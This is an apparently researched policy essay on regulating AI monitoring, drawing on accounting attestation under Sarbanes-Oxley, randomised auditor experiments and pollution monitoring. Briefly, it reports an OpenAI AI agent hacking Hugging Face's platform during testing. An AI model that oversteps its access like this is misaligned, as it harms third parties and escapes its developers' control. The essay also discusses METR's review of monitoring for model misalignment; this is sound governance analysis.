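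Rice, Weber and Wu found no evidence that the silent companies did worse on any of the four outcomes, as they should have if regulators and investors punished silence. The companies that had warned investors often did worse. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, they were 5–10% more likely to face class actions, 15–26% more likely to have top management turnover, 6–9% more likely to change auditors, and about 6% more likely to face SEC action. (It is unclear from the summary whether these are percentage points.) The evidence was weakest for SEC action. The pattern also held among companies with signs of intentional misreporting, for which silence is hardest to excuse.

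The reason is probably that a reported weakness can be used as evidence against the managers who reported it. Investors who sue over misstated accounts have to establish intent. A chief financial officer who reported a weakness in March can't plausibly claim in November not to have known of any problem, while one who reported effective controls can. UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, named after the study, quotes Weber making the same point about the SEC, which has an easier case against managers who admitted knowing of a problem. Weber had expected light penalties for failing to report weaknesses, such as managers or auditors losing their jobs, but found very few penalties of any kind.

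It is less certain that the warnings caused the worse outcomes. Companies in financial trouble, or with earlier control problems, were more likely to report a weakness, and they also get sued and replace their managers more often. Rice, Weber and Wu adjusted for several differences between companies but can't have accounted for every one. This uncertainty matters less for the finding that nobody systematically punished silence, because a company that kept quiet had little to fear even if the warnings did no harm.

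The sample also leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it in time to avoid a restatement, so it does not capture the main benefit of disclosure. Reporting weaknesses may benefit many companies in the long run, but a finance chief deciding this quarter sees immediate harm and a benefit that may never become visible. Replacing managers who allowed weak controls may also be good for shareholders, but those same managers decide whether to disclose.

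### Safe harbours and penalties for silence

A rule can lower the cost of reporting, raise the cost of silence, or do both. Some invented numbers for the X-ray provider show how the two interact. Telling its customers about the scanner problem costs the provider €1 million in lost sales. There is a 20% chance that the failure later becomes public. If it does, the provider loses a further €10 million if it had warned customers, because patients can prove it knew, and €8 million if it hadn't.

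Reporting then costs €1 million plus 20% of €10 million, or €3 million on average. Silence costs 20% of €8 million, or €1.6 million. To make the two equal, the regulator has to add a €7 million penalty for silence to the €8 million. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. If one cuts the €10 million loss to €4 million, reporting costs only €1.8 million on average, and a €1 million penalty for silence is enough.

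| Chance that the failure becomes public | Safe harbour | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Penalty for silence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | €3.0 million | €1.6 million | €7 million |
| 20% | Yes | €1.8 million | €1.6 million | €1 million |
| 5% | No | €1.5 million | €0.4 million | €22 million |
| 5% | Yes | €1.2 million | €0.4 million | €16 million |

The numbers leave out the provider's conscience and the chance that a warned customer prevents the harm, so they somewhat overstate the appeal of staying silent. But they show that neither tool works well if failures are rarely exposed. At a 5% chance of exposure, even with a generous safe harbour, the regulator would still need a penalty twice as large as everything the provider would otherwise lose.

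A safe harbour that blocks patients' claims for compensation encourages companies to report at the expense of the people harmed. A narrower version would reduce fines and stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as proof of intent, but patients could still use other evidence to recover their losses. It should also require detail, because otherwise every provider has a reason to file a vague report about staffing each year and claim protection for whatever goes wrong that year. The X-ray provider should get protection only if it names the scanner, the kind of image and the dates, and tells the affected hospitals before an outsider finds the problem.

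In accounting, companies can already be penalised for not reporting weaknesses. Federal law prohibits untrue or misleading statements about material facts, and Rice, Weber and Wu argue that this covers a false report of effective controls. They call for strict enforcement but concede that it will be hard, because judging whether a control works requires so much discretion. Ege, a co-author of a later study, told the American Accounting Association (2017) that the study's results should give regulators a further incentive to penalise companies that fail to report weaknesses.

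If a penalty applies only when a company knew of a failure, the company can avoid it by not looking for failures. The AI Act's reporting deadlines have the same flaw. A drafter can reduce the problem by also penalising providers that miss failures a competent monitoring programme would have found. This requires a standard for competent monitoring, such as a minimum detection rate.

Employees can raise the chance that a failure becomes public. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who happens to find a problem may therefore not be covered, although other whistleblower laws may still apply.

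### What happened after OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI disclosed its own part in the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed the company by early October. Bonta sued in November. He claims that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

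OpenAI's case is weak evidence for the pattern in Rice, Weber and Wu, even though the company was sued four months after disclosing an incident. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep it quiet. The lawsuit also targets the safeguards, and a state that never sued over a disclosed failure would be granting complete immunity. Other AI companies were still coming forward after OpenAI did, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), and OpenAI was revealing further incidents when the subpoena arrived. Those disclosures came before the lawsuit, so it would be stronger evidence if companies stopped disclosing incidents in 2027.

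California considered the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, so in the state's view OpenAI was not legally required to report it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Herbosch considers the same incident reportable under the EU AI Act. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

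There seems to be no public count yet of the incident reports that companies have filed under California's law or the EU's rules. SB 53, as passed, requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Even then, a total will be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that every incident fell below the reporting threshold, that companies missed incidents, or that they found incidents and didn't report them. It would help if the office also published how many incidents it learned of from victims, journalists and other companies, and how many of those the developer had reported first. The ratio between the two would be roughly the AI equivalent of the 32.4%.

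### 480 AI incidents

There are no official figures, so *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) tries to measure compliance from public accounts of AI failures. It starts with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage. It keeps incidents from 2020 to 2026 about how organisations manage AI systems after release, and removes misuse, scams, misinformation and copyright disputes, which leaves 480.

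A program then searched each incident's text for keywords and combined the results with the database's fields, such as how serious the incident was and who detected it. It scored the incidents against nine provisions of the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US risk framework from NIST. It rated each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

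Of the 480 incidents, 370 (77.1%) were rated non-compliant with Article 72 on post-market monitoring. About 45 were at least partially compliant, and the remaining 65 or so had too little evidence to score. Among incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no sign of a formal report.

These figures don't show that 77% of companies failed to monitor their systems. A journalist who writes about a hiring tool that rejected older applicants has little reason to mention the provider's monitoring, and may have no way to find out about it. Mumtaz and colleagues aim to distinguish missing evidence from non-compliance, but they also describe the 77.1% as incidents that show "no evidence" of monitoring. Incident reports under Article 73 go to authorities, not newspapers, so their absence from press coverage is even weaker evidence of non-compliance.

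Most of these organisations also had no such duty at the time, because the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The 77.1% is a share of all 480 incidents, including some from outside the EU, although Article 72 covers only high-risk systems. The study estimates how often public accounts of a failure mention monitoring, not how often companies breached Article 72.

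Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a comparison between incidents that organisations detected themselves and those that outsiders detected. Of the 24 in the first group, 87.5% were at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. But the program used the detection method as part of its evidence for monitoring, so an incident that internal monitoring had detected got credit for monitoring almost by definition. Some of the difference therefore comes from the scoring. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the first group is small, that the organisations in it may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses failures that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. They leave checking the program's scores against those of human experts to future research.

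That last gap in the database resembles the problem with restating companies. If the hospital with the new scanner notices the misranked lungs in the first week and fixes them, no newspaper reports it and the case never enters the database, but if the hospital takes a year and a patient dies, the case probably does. A set of public failures will therefore overrepresent bad monitoring, however common good monitoring is.

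The result for withdrawals is more useful because news coverage is much more likely to mention a withdrawal than a monitoring plan, although keywords are a crude way to detect either. In 57.5% of the incidents, the program found signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. If the figure is roughly right, organisations often act once a failure is public, which makes it worse that so many failures never become public.

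### Why AI has no restatement

Rice and Weber could do their study because companies correct their accounts in public. A company whose accounts are wrong often finds the error eventually, because the cash doesn't match the books, a customer disputes an invoice, or a new finance chief goes through the old files. The company must announce any Big R restatement under Item 4.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K. PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) puts the rate of these restatements at around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024. With several thousand public companies, researchers get more than a hundred cases a year in which to compare what a company reported with what was true.

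Many AI errors are never checked against a record like a bank balance. Unless an employer reassesses the applicants its hiring tool rejected, a wrongful rejection leaves no trace for a later auditor to find, and nothing will contradict a monitoring report that listed no problems. The X-ray system is easier to check, but nobody has to compare the radiologists' readings with its old rankings.

Journal of Accountancy's *Financial restatements drop a good sign for reporting quality* reports that restatements fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022. Companies may have made fewer errors or admitted to fewer, but accounting at least has an established process that finds hundreds of errors a year. If AI incident reports fell by half, regulators couldn't even be sure that anyone had looked for incidents.

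Lawmakers could require something similar to a restatement. A provider that confirmed a serious failure would have to work out when it began, rerun or recheck the affected outputs, tell the people concerned, and publish a correction to every monitoring report covering the period. Suppose the X-ray hospital discovers the scanner problem at the end of September. It would have to report that sensitivity had been 60% since March, not 80%, that about 280 more patients than usual had waited too long, and that seven monthly reports had been wrong. Anyone could then count how often clean monitoring reports are later corrected, and judge how far to trust the next one.

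The duty to report would cover only failures that somebody finds, so employers would still need to regularly recheck some rejected applicants. Companies would also have to keep their logs longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

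## What an independent check adds

Rice and Weber identified companies that had kept quiet about weak controls, and all of them had an auditor who agreed that the controls were effective. An attestation therefore doesn't guarantee that controls work, but it could still be worth paying for if companies do worse without one. It is hard to tell whether they do, because the companies exempt from attestation are mostly smaller or younger and would probably make more errors anyway.

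### Companies near the $75 million line

The ideal study would exempt companies at random. The closest substitute is the SEC's phase-in of Section 404. From 2004, companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands had to comply, while smaller ones could wait. A company with $74 million of public shares is much like one with $76 million, so *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this cutoff to isolate the act's effects. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, meaning roughly that they were slower to count doubtful profits. Compliance was also costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

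This is fairly strong evidence about Section 404 as a whole, but it can't isolate what the auditor adds, because the smaller companies could also delay management's own assessment. Iliev's other comparison comes closer, because foreign companies below $700 million could delay only the auditor's part. Both comparisons cover the first years of the rule, when everyone was still learning how to comply, and neither is strong evidence about a company with $1.5 billion of public shares today.

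A size threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) warns of "bunching", where unusually many companies sit just below a threshold. If companies with poor controls try hardest to stay below it, the companies on either side are no longer alike.

Restatement rates give a broader but cruder comparison. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies generally restated more often than the others between 2005 and 2011. The gap was probably modest, because exempt companies made up 62% of the companies that restated (2,834 of 4,536) and about 61% of all public companies in 2010. Later SEC figures, which GAO reproduced in 2025, divide the companies into more groups.

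| Type of company, 2014–2016 | Attestation required | Share making a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million in public shares | No | 2.5% |
| $75 million to $700 million | Yes | 2.7% |
| $700 million or more | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

The smallest companies, which had no attestation, restated about as often as the mid-sized companies that had one. This comparison is ambiguous. Smaller companies usually have weaker controls, so the similar rates suggest that attestation achieves little, but a company can restate an error only after someone finds it, and companies whose controls no outsider tests may find fewer of their errors. The 4.0% rate for emerging growth companies is just as ambiguous, because they are young as well as exempt from attestation.

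A more recent change, in 2020, allows a better test. The SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from the attestation rule, even if they had up to $700 million of public shares, and many of them stopped buying attestations. One study, cited in the SEC's 2026 proposal, found no significant difference afterwards between the exempt companies and those still subject to the rule, either in the weaknesses that management reported or in the quality of the accounts.

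This is the best evidence that some companies can do without attestation, but it has a weakness that the SEC points out in discussing its new proposal. Companies that lose the requirement have usually had their controls tested recently, so any decline should be gradual, and a study of the first few years could easily miss it.

### What exempt companies don't report

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated how many exempt companies reported effective controls when their controls were probably weak, and what this cost. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that future earnings were $719 million lower because companies didn't repair weaknesses they hadn't acknowledged. They also estimated that shares were overvalued by $935 million for a time because investors didn't know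 about the weaknesses.

The last figure is mostly a transfer, because someone who buys an overpriced share loses what the seller gains. That is unfair to some investors, but it isn't the same kind of loss as $719 million in earnings. The $388 million should therefore be compared with the $719 million, and on those numbers the exemption was a bad bargain.

The comparison is closer than it looks. Nobody can observe an undisclosed weakness directly, so Ge and colleagues had to infer which companies had one, and companies with signs of weak controls may earn less for other reasons. The $388 million also covers only fees. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 to its audit fees and $400,000 in internal costs. If that ratio were typical, the exemption would have saved companies about $700 million, and those savings would nearly equal the estimated losses.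 One company's projection is weak evidence for the ratio, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on internal costs that nobody records separately.

A 2011 study by the SEC's staff, which the SEC quotes in its proposal, concluded that auditors' testing had generally led companies to disclose deficiencies that management had not disclosed before. Yet companies without an auditor's attestation report ineffective controls more often than companies with one, because their controls are worse to begin with. A regulator who compared only the rates of reported weakness might wrongly conclude that auditors suppress bad news.

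### Adverse opinions and later fraud

An auditor who finds a material weakness must issue an adverse opinion. In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2017), Donelson, Ege and McInnis found that such opinions give some warning of undiscovered fraud. A material weakness predicted that a fraud would come to light within the next three years. According to GAO, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 (28%) of the 127 frauds in the sample.

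Whether the 28% rate makes an adverse opinion a useful warning depends on how often auditors also issue one to honest companies. Suppose that 1% of companies are hiding a fraud, and that auditors issue adverse opinions to 28% of those and 8% of the rest (the 1% and 8% are invented). Out of 10,000 companies, 820 get an adverse opinion, and 28 of those, or 3.4%, are hiding a fraud. That is about four times the 0.8% rate among companies with a clean opinion, which should help an inspector decide whom to visit first. But 97% of the companies on the inspector's list would be innocent, and 72 of the 100 companies hiding a fraud wouldn't be on it.

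The record for ordinary misstatements is similar. In a 2023 study included in GAO's review, 34% of companies that later restated their accounts had received an adverse opinion during the period of the misstatement or the year before. Auditors missed the problem at the other 66%, giving favourable opinions that they revised once it was public. The study's conclusion that auditors were "somewhat effective" at early warning seems about right.

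An auditor could also prevent errors without reporting a weakness. If a finance chief hires two more accountants in October because the auditor is coming in January, the controls pass and no adverse opinion appears. The figures on warnings would not include this effect, which may be the larger part of the benefit.

### What attestation costs

Auditors rarely bill for the attestation separately, because they combine it with the ordinary audit of the accounts. GAO therefore measured how much total audit fees rose at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median increase was $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to test the controls early, and they rose by $47,000 the year after.

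Some of the 13% is probably not due to attestation, because companies usually lose the exemption by growing, and growing companies pay more for audits anyway. After adjusting for revenue in a sample of 96 companies, GAO found that those subject to attestation paid 19% higher fees. GAO says that neither sample represents public companies in general. Other estimates are similar in size. The SEC put the total cost at $210,000 per company per year in 2019, and a 2017 study found that fees rose 8.8%, or about $100,000.

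GAO also relied on small samples to study the benefits. It read 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 and found that 41 of the 56 exempt companies (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one sample in seven. GAO sent its 2013 survey to 746 companies, and a quarter replied. It left out exempt companies that had never bought an attestation, which are the ones most likely to think it a waste of money.

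Coates and Srinivasan's review of the research found that the act's direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on smaller companies, but declined over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied it. The first years of any audit regime, including one for AI, will probably look like poor value. A legislature that reviews the regime after two years would see the start-up costs and very little of the benefit.

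### Controls built for the auditor

Cunningham argued in testimony to Congress that attestation leads companies to design controls that are easy to audit, an objection that no reduction in fees would answer. This is the problem Power described, arising here in accounting. A finance team might require a second signature on every invoice because an auditor can count signatures.

Some evidence supports Cunningham. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million, far faster than the company had grown. Auditors and finance executives said that PCAOB inspectors were finding more low-level issues and demanding more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had inspected consistently. Perhaps both sides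 are right, and auditors who fear a bad inspection document far more than the standard requires.

The evidence of benefit doesn't really contradict Cunningham's criticism, because it mostly concerns whether a company has an attestation at all, while the criticism concerns how companies and auditors spend their effort once there is one. Auditors may well find a weakness that management missed during the first 1,000 hours of testing, yet produce only paperwork in the last 1,000. Several audit committee members told GAO that attestation brings rigour and discipline, and most companies in a consultancy's surveys from 2019 to 2021 named better controls as one of its main benefits. But people who have paid for an attestation have some reason to believe that it worked, and they can easily mistake better documentation for better controls.

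The value of an independent check on AI monitoring depends on what the auditor tests. If the auditor of the X-ray system checks that staff held twelve monthly meetings, the provider will make sure that hospitals hold them. If the auditor takes 50 X-rays from the new scanner on which radiologists confirmed a collapsed lung and counts how many the system ranked as urgent, the provider can prepare only by making the system work on that scanner or finding out that it doesn't.

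### How the requirement shrank

Congress and the regulators have cut back the attestation requirement several times.

- 2004: the PCAOB adopted its first standard for auditing internal controls, and companies with at least $75 million of public shares began to comply.
- 2007: the PCAOB replaced that standard with a shorter one, now *AS 2201*, and removed procedures it considered unnecessary.
- 2010: after the SEC had postponed the start for smaller companies several times, Congress exempted them permanently. About 5,500 companies benefited.
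- 2012: Congress exempted emerging growth companies for up to five years after they go public.
- 2020: the SEC exempted companies with low revenue, as described above.
- May 2026: the SEC proposed to exempt every company except the largest established ones.

Under the proposal, a company would need an attestation only if it had at least $2 billion of public shares, two years in a row, and had been filing reports for at least 60 months. About 81% of companies would fall outside the requirement, but that figure includes those already exempt. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would be newly exempt, about 60% of those that now need an attestation. (The 64.6% that Mondaq gives for today is the share of companies outside the largest size category. Some of those still need an attestation, so the share exempt today is closer to 55%.)

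The SEC hadn't adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026. Accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees and are lobbying to protect them, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Spread over 1,596 companies, that is about $250,000 each, a little above GAO's median. The firms know more than anyone about what attestation finds, but a legislator should discount what they say about its value.

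The SEC's main reassurance is that the companies it would exempt account for only about 6.5% of the value of all public shares. Georgiev objects that this measure treats the market as one portfolio, while the law requires each company to inform its own investors. He also shows that the 60-month rule extends well beyond small companies. GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with 75,000 employees and $144 billion of public shares, would become exempt because it separated from General Electric too recently. It already has an attestation, so the exemption wouldn't spare it the work of setting up controls.

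The 60-month rule would also cover AI companies that go public. An accounting partner quoted in Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (2026) expects that OpenAI and Anthropic would need no attestation for their first 60 months. Under current rules, they would generally need one by their second annual report. The attestation would cover only their accounts, not the safety of their models, but it is the only outside test of internal controls that US law would currently require of them as public companies.

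Weighting by market value would make even less sense in an AI rule. An investor can spread savings over hundreds of companies, so a failure at one small company does limited damage. A patient with one X-ray can't spread the risk that way, and a six-hour wait is just as dangerous when the provider is a start-up. An exemption for AI companies should depend on how many people a system affects and how badly it could harm them.

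Cost is still a real argument for some kind of exemption, and the SEC says companies can judge for themselves whether an attestation is worth buying. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought one in 2024. The SEC acknowledges that a company making this choice may ignore benefits to others, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. Drafters who make AI audits voluntary should expect similarly low take-up.

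### Who picks and pays the auditor

All these studies compare having an auditor with not having one, under a system where the company pays the auditor. An experiment in India tested what happens when that payment arrangement changes.

Gujarat, an industrial state in the west of the country, required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. For two years they left about half of 473 plants under the old system and put the rest, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

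- The auditors were no longer the plants' choice. The researchers assigned them at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, whatever the report said.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%, and their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill or equipment can't explain the false readings.

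The plants also polluted less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much plants differ from each other, and the worst polluters cut the most. This is the part that matters for monitoring mandates, because it shows better reports leading to less harm, and not only to better reports. It also depended on a regulator that the worst polluters had reason to fear. (The state's later pollution market appears in "Tying consequences to what the monitor reads".)

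The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. A legislator who copied only the cheapest change, perhaps random assignment, couldn't count on the same result. The study also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors and plants that meet repeatedly might find new ways to cooperate, though random assignment makes that harder.

American accounting has partly adopted one of the four changes. PCAOB inspectors review a selection of audits, which resembles a back-check, but companies still pick and pay their auditors. Outside scrutiny may also be weakening, as the PCAOB has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

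### The same rules for an X-ray system

All four changes would work for the X-ray system. Providers would pay into a fund, and the authority would assign each provider an auditor from an approved list. The auditor would compare the system's rankings with what radiologists found and report its sensitivity for each type of scanner. A second team would repeat the comparison for some of the hospitals.

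The second team wouldn't need much data to expose a false report. Suppose the auditor reports a sensitivity of 80% on the new scanner, and the real figure is 60%. If the second team picks 50 confirmed cases of collapsed lung at random, the chance that the system caught 40 or more (80%) is well under 1%.

A small inspectorate also achieves more with back-checks than with visits to companies. If the authority rechecks one report in ten, a provider that files one false report a year has a 90% chance of going undetected. An audit firm that signs 20 false reports a year has only a 12% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). The firm also has more to lose, provided the authority strikes dishonest auditors off the list.

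A randomly assigned auditor may know nothing about X-ray software. The authority could draw from a list of specialists, but if only three firms qualify, the firms will soon know every provider and hope to be hired for other work. Barring them from selling consulting services to the companies they audit would help, but it would also make auditing less profitable and so keep the list short.

### Proposals for frontier AI companies

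A second team can repeat a measurement of chimney emissions or X-rays and get roughly the same answer. This is mostly not possible with frontier models, so proposals for auditing frontier companies can't rely on it.

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* for a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. It would look for ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture than managers might, and take reports from whistleblowers. Such a team can see everything without negotiating over trade secrets. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture it, that it adds friction, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise ineffective practices. The Gujarat results make capture the most worrying of these problems, because employees depend on the company for much more than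 one year's audit fee.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors verify companies' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Stating the level is a good idea because it lets readers tell a two-week review from an auditor's permanent presence. In accounting, by contrast, "effective" means the same on every report, however thoroughly the auditor checked. But the upper levels depend on methods that researchers still have to develop, and a company could advertise the lowest level as though an auditor had certified its models safe.

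A "Sarbanes-Oxley for AI" would go further. As under the original act, the chief executive would certify each year that the company's monitoring works, and an independent firm would attest to it. The advantage is that one named person would be answerable. But auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley had a definition of material weakness to apply, and anyone could check their work against the many restatements companies issued. Without a detection rate, a chief executive who certifies that AI monitoring is "effective" is certifying only that the company has a monitoring programme. If Congress passed such a law before anyone had settled what to measure, the auditors would have to decide, and they would probably choose whatever is easiest to test.

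Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Its members fund it and the SEC supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay specialists more than a government department can, and it could assign and pay the auditors itself, as in Gujarat. But FINRA has thousands of members, so it can anger any one of them without risking much of its funding, while a frontier AI body might get most of its money from five companies. A fixed levy set by law would protect its independence better than membership fees, and a board without a company majority would also help.

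The proposals could be combined, and an internal team would make an outside auditor's job easier. But if a legislature can manage only one reform, the evidence favours taking the choice and payment of the auditor away from the company. When Gujarat tried this, the same audit firms became far more honest within two years. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors still miss about two-thirds of the problems that later lead to restatements, after more than twenty years.

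### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what an outsider can learn from access. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. METR published its review of that claim on 20 October 2026.

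METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Why the risk is low matters more than the conclusion that it is low, because capabilities are growing quickly. A claim of low risk that depends on good safeguards may still hold for next year's model, but one that depends on limited capability could stop being true with the next release. An auditor who could answer only "effective" or "not effective", as under *AS 2201*, would have had to endorse Anthropic's conclusion, and readers would never have learned that the auditor disagreed with the argument for it.

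METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider with only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic, and could not have corrected the mistake. This is one case and rests on METR's judgement, but one would expect a company that chooses which examples to publish to make its monitoring look stronger. METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in the same month, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

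Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for letting METR publish criticism of this kind. But a company that dislikes a review can give the next reviewer less access, or pick a gentler one, and the public might not notice. A mandate could prevent this by giving the auditor a legal right to the unpublished evidence. It could also require the auditor to say publicly whether that evidence made the company look better or worse, even if the examples have to stay secret.

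## Tying consequences to what the monitor reads

Even an auditor with full access checks a company only periodically, and a Sarbanes-Oxley report describes a company's controls on one day of the year. Many power stations have instruments in their chimneys that measure pollution directly every hour. If continuous monitoring makes companies fix problems anywhere, it should do so there.

### How a chimney reading becomes a bill

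A continuous emissions monitor draws gas from the chimney through a probe and passes it to an analyser. For sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain, the analyser typically shines ultraviolet light on the sample and works out the concentration from how the gas responds. Another instrument measures how much gas flows up the chimney. A computer multiplies the two to get the mass for each hour:

pounds per hour = 1.66 × 10^−7 × concentration (parts per million) × flow (cubic feet per hour)

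At 500 parts per million and 50 million cubic feet an hour, this comes to 4,150 pounds, or roughly two US tons.

The US Acid Rain Program puts a price on each ton of sulphur dioxide a power company emits. The company needs one allowance per ton, and companies can trade allowances. The plant above uses about two an hour and can sell any it saves by cutting emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Policy Manual* (2015) explains that allowances keep a consistent value only if someone measures actual emissions accurately. The agency issued the monitoring rules in 1993, and other trading programmes have since adopted them, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

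Operators have to keep proving that their instruments work. The testing rules, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, require a daily calibration test: the operator feeds the analyser a gas of known concentration and checks the reading against that value. Once or twice a year, testers also measure the same chimney's emissions with separate reference equipment.

A plant could still switch off its monitor when emissions are high. To discourage this, the operator must enter a substitute value for every operating hour without a valid reading. *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), makes the substitute worse for the operator as the share of hours with valid data falls. The last column of the table applies the rule to a hypothetical plant that actually emitted 80 tons during a 40-hour gap.

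| Hours with valid data | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a longer gap | Tons charged for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher | 96 |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher | 104 |
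| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | Same | 120 |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | Same | 240 |

A plant can still sometimes gain by losing data. If a plant with a good record burned unusually dirty coal for those 40 hours and emitted 200 tons, losing the data would save it 104 allowances. But it couldn't do this often, because each gap pushes it towards the bottom row.

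### Surat: the same monitors, with and without a price

As with attestation, the plants that a programme like this covers usually differ from those it leaves out, so its effect is hard to measure. An experiment in Surat, a city of 7 million in Gujarat, avoids this problem. The state regulator required 318 large coal-burning plants to install continuous particulate monitors. Of these, 162 were randomly assigned to a new permit market, and the other 156 stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of pollution and relied on occasional visits by inspectors and auditors. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for about a year of trading between September 2019 and April 2021.

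In the market, a plant needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted. The regulator gave away 80% of the permits, auctioned the rest, and lowered the total from 280 tons a month to 170. Each trading period lasted four to six weeks. A plant that ended a period without enough permits paid a fine of twice the maximum permit price for each missing kilogram, out of a deposit it had made in advance. Two plants fell short in the first period. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, and it paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

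Over the whole experiment, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Beforehand, only 66% of them had met the concentration limit, but the two figures measure different things because a plant in the market can comply by buying permits. More importantly, plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than the other group. The market also cut the running costs of pollution control by an estimated 11% for any given level of emissions.

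Both groups had the same kind of monitor, so the monitors alone can't explain the difference. An earlier randomised trial also found that installing them had no effect on emissions. Under existing Indian rules, only samples taken in person can support a penalty, so a manager has little to fear from violations that the monitor records. An AI log may achieve just as little if no authority can base a penalty or a withdrawal on it.

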